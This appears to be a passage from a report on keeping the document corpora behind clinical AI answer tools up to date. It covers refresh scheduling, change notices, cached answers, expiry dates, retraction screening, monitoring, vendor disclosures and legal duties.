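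The best policy can leave the fastest-changing page unrefreshed. If five pages change one, two, three, four and five times a day and share five refreshes, it gives the first four between 1.14 and 1.36 refreshes each and the fifth none. A search engine might accept that, but a hospital could not stop refreshing its fastest-changing advice, which may concern new drugs for serious diseases.

### When some errors do more harm

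The case for even refreshing is based on the assumption that every outdated page matters equally. In the two-page example, the proportional policy does better than the even one once an error on the fast page is more than about 1.63 times as harmful as an error on the slow page, so a modest difference in harm can reverse the result. If errors on the slow page are more harmful, the case for even refreshing gets stronger. The seven-and-three split does better than both policies in each of the last two columns, so an operator does better to work out a schedule than to adopt either simple rule.

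Cho's thesis also gives an example in which a crawler makes six refreshes a day across six pages, three of which have double weight. A page that changes three times a day gets no refreshes at normal weight, but at double weight it gets 1.62 a day, more than any other page.

Wolf and colleagues based their weights on how often an outdated copy would embarrass a search engine's operator. They multiplied the chance that a user sees and clicks on the page by the chance that the old copy gives a wrong answer to the query. A hospital could multiply the number of questions that rely on a document by the chance that a change makes the answer wrong and by the harm a wrong answer would do. Azar, Horvitz and colleagues (2018), in *Tractable near-optimal policies for crawling*, found a fast way to calculate the best refresh rates for any set of weights when refreshes happen at random times. A page gets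 no refreshes if its importance divided by its change rate falls below a cutoff. A medical document below that cutoff is a good candidate for a live lookup, because a stored copy would seldom be right.

For most clinical corpora, though, the bottleneck is staff time rather than downloading. Lewis, Thio and colleagues collected their NICE documents in one day, and a program could repeat that every night. But staff have to check that a new table loaded correctly or decide whether a changed guideline conflicts with the hospital's own protocol. The weights are more useful for deciding which of these tasks to do first. *ERRAND* (2026) tested a similar idea on the stored knowledge of AI agents that could make only a limited number of checks. At the standard budget, agents that chose which items to recheck by priority succeeded 71.9% of the time, compared with 61.9% for agents that rechecked eagerly.

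### Refreshing on a schedule

Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026), in *ChurnBench*, measured what a refresh schedule prevents. They simulated a company's software licences, staff, prices and contracts, and asked an AI system 180 questions about them. The system refreshed staff status and licence assignments daily, prices weekly and contract terms every 30 days. The researchers then turned the schedule off and counted the answers that were wrong because the data was outdated:

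| | Copy first made 1 day earlier | Copy first made 28 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled refresh on | 7 | 4 |
| Scheduled refresh off | 7 | 45 |

With the schedule on, all four outdated answers at 28 days came from prices. Contract terms were the oldest data but caused none in either 28-day test, because contracts rarely changed. Errors depended on the refresh interval multiplied by the rate of change (rT in the freshness formula). This pattern should carry over to a hospital, but the counts don't, because the simulation used one model and invented data.

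A refresh also has to deal with the old passages. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a system that saves a dated snapshot of its help pages at each refresh and searches only the latest one. Earlier snapshots stay in storage, so staff can check what the system had when it gave a particular answer. Documents that an issuer withdraws without replacing also drop out of the search, because they are missing from the next snapshot. But a document will also be missing if its download fails, so the operator should compare each new snapshot with the last one and confirm any disappearance with the issuer.

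### Notices of change and stored answers

An issuer can also announce its changes, as NICE does in its monthly lists, so that the operator can update a document at once. However, these notices also bring in many trivial changes. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, used a small language model to judge 396 cases in which a web page had changed. Only 34.3% of the changes were judged to affect the answer to the question. The others included changes to rotating banners and view counters.

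Checking a web server for changes is a poor substitute for a notice from the issuer. A program can check with a server whether a page has changed since the last visit, but in a live test only 11.3% of servers reported that it had not, so the program usually had to download the page again. Some notices also never arrive. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) covers how to plan crawler visits when signals are unreliable. A simpler safeguard for a hospital is to act on notices as they arrive and also refresh everything on a schedule.

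A system may still give old answers after its corpus is updated, because many systems save time and money by storing answers and reusing them for similar questions. Mansoor and colleagues' system stores answers, lists of links and pages, each of which can go out of date separately. It reuses an answer only if the estimated risk that the answer is outdated is at most 10%. The measured error after 24 hours was much lower, at 0.1% for the best version, but a 10% limit would still be too loose for questions about drug doses.

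One remedy is to record which passages each stored answer used, and delete the answer when any of them changes. That would miss an answer made outdated by a new document it never cited, so clearing all stored answers at every refresh is safer. Neither method updates a PDF on a ward computer or a dose table that someone pasted into a local protocol. Those copies need a named owner and a link to the original.

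### Expiry dates

An operator can give each document an expiry date and remove it from the search if nobody has reviewed it by then. Unlike a refresh or a notice, this works even when everyone forgets about the document. Stored answers based on the document need the same expiry date, or they will outlast it.

A four-year limit would have removed the 25 expired Spanish recommendations, but also 88 that still held. If doctors asked about each recommendation equally often, the limit would be worthwhile only if giving an outdated answer did at least 3.5 times as much harm as withholding a sound one (88 ÷ 25). That might be true for a dangerous drug. But only one of the 25 changed direction, so for much of the corpus the limit would probably do more harm than good.

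The loss is smaller if the system warns the doctor that a document is overdue for review and still shows it. If the operator removes the document, the system should state that it has no reviewed guideline on the subject, because otherwise the model may answer from its training data. Elsevier removes old textbook editions from its ClinicalKey library in stages. According to *How often are books and journals on ClinicalKey updated?*, an old edition disappears from search results when a new one comes out, but readers with a direct link can use it for another 12 months, with a notice giving the removal date.

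### Screening for retractions

A corpus that includes research papers also needs screening for retractions, and Thelwall's tests showed that the language model can't do this from memory. Tools that can draw on more than a model's memory have also done poorly. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers in the summer of 2025. For each paper, they requested an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it was retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. The three tools designed for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did not answer all five correctly for any paper. SciSpace included a retracted paper in its topic overviews without a warning in eight of the 15 cases.

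The scoring was strict, and a tool that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction got no points. When the researchers repeated each question, Consensus's score changed about a quarter of the time, so a hospital can't conclude from one good answer that a tool screens its sources.

Screening for retracted papers works better as a separate program that compares the identifier of every paper in the corpus with a list of retractions. The program has to run regularly, because a journal may retract a paper years after the operator loaded it. When the program finds a match, it should remove the paper from ordinary searches or attach a warning, delete stored answers that cite the paper, and alert staff to any local protocol that relies on it.

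No list of retracted papers is complete. In MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, avoids calling its database comprehensive, because people have to compile it by hand. Publishers also label retractions inconsistently. Authors often post copies of their papers on preprint servers, and a program that matches only the journal's identifier could miss those copies. MSK Library recommends checking several sources of retraction data.

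The four policies leave different gaps:

| Policy | Old passages | Stored answers and local copies | What it can miss or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled refresh | Leave the search when the new snapshot replaces them | Stay unless the operator clears them | Changes since the last refresh |
| Notice of change | Leave the search when staff act on the notice | The operator can delete answers that cite the document | Changes without a notice |
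| Expiry date | Leave the search if nobody reviews them in time | Need the same expiry date | Sound advice that is overdue for review |
| Retraction screening | Leave the search or carry a warning | Need checking against the same list | Unlisted retractions and preprint copies |

A hospital could reasonably refresh guidelines nightly, use notices for urgent safety changes, and screen papers. Expiry dates suit documents with no outside issuer to supply updates, such as the hospital's own protocols.

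### Monitoring the system

A simple counter can mislead an operator about whether these measures are working. Singh and colleagues' software counted how often an item had passed its refresh date when a question arrived. The count was zero with the schedule on, because every item was refreshed in time, and also with the schedule off, because the program had stopped checking. They recommend recording the time of each item's last refresh.

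The most direct test is a set of questions whose answers have recently changed. Staff take a change from the issuer's list, write a question about it, and ask the system every day until the new answer appears. For the doctor's question about the EAU guideline, they would count the days from the March 2025 edition until the system stopped naming sacituzumab govitecan. This would measure the whole delay, including any from stored answers. The set should also include questions about advice that an issuer withdrew without replacing, and about old advice that still holds, so that a system can't pass just by choosing whatever is newest.

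When the system gets a question wrong, staff can use Singh and colleagues' method to find out why. If the answer was right on the date of the last refresh, the copy is outdated. If it was never right, the error has another cause, and more frequent refreshes won't fix it. In their simulation, the system got 35% of the questions wrong at 28 days even with the refresh schedule on, but outdated data caused only four of those errors.

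The age of cited documents is easy to track automatically. A high average age is not an error in itself, but if doctors ask much the same questions and the average rises by a month every month, the corpus has probably stopped updating. Recent citations are not proof of quality. In *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined 4,979 citations from OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions. Most were recent, and the researchers did not confirm any as invented, but they did not test whether the sources supported the answers.

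Audits against the live source can find problems that the other two methods miss. Staff compare a random sample of stored passages with the issuer's website. If 300 passages all match, staff can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all stored passages differ from the website. They should also take a sample from the issuer's list of current guidelines and check that each sampled guideline is in the corpus, because a sample of stored passages can't show that a guideline is missing.

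Repeated audits also show how often documents change, though counting only the audits that found a change gives too low an estimate. Cho describes a crawler that visits a page daily for ten days and finds it changed on six visits. Dividing six by ten gives 0.6 changes a day, but the page may have changed more than once between visits. Cho's method accounts for this and gives about 0.8. An operator that checks a guideline once a year would undercount in the same way and set its refresh interval too long.

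A good test result for a commercial tool soon loses its value. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 evaluations, notes that the tool's continuous updates make it hard to apply a result from one date to another. A hospital that buys such a tool should keep testing it with its own dated questions.

### What operators disclose

Companies that sell clinical answer tools often publish only vague information about updates. Elsevier's *How often does ClinicalKey AI update its content sources?*, dated February 2026, is relatively specific. It describes a daily process that supplies new and updated content to the tool's library, but adds that the frequency varies by type of content, with books changing when a new edition or correction comes out. Medscape describes its AI tool as "updated continuously", with new studies and guidelines added as they are published. Wolters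 Kluwer's *Building the GenAI Bridge* describes the content behind its tool, UpToDate Expert AI, as "continuously updated", but neither description specifies an interval.

A daily process brings a revised drug page into the AI tool within about a day, but editors first have to notice the change in practice and revise the page. These statements also concern adding material to the tools, while the danger to patients comes from outdated material that remains in them. In a guide to clinical tools, librarians at Quinnipiac University write that they do not know whether OpenEvidence's pool of papers includes retracted ones.

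### Legal duties

An operator's legal duties depend partly on whether its tool counts as a medical device. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports health professionals' decisions. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. A citation to a withdrawn guideline does little to help that review unless the doctor can see that the issuer has withdrawn it. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to collect and analyse safety and performance data throughout a device's lifetime. In England, the 2018 version of the health service standard DCB0160 requires organisations to manage the clinical risks of the IT systems they use, which would include the risk of outdated advice.

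None of these three texts sets a refresh interval for a corpus. Later laws and guidance, including the EU's AI Act of 2024, may add duties for a particular tool, so an operator needs up-to-date legal advice. A hospital can also put its requirements in the contract, such as a maximum delay between an issuer's change and the tool's update, a shorter limit for withdrawals and retractions, and a rule that every answer show when the system last checked each cited document against its source.
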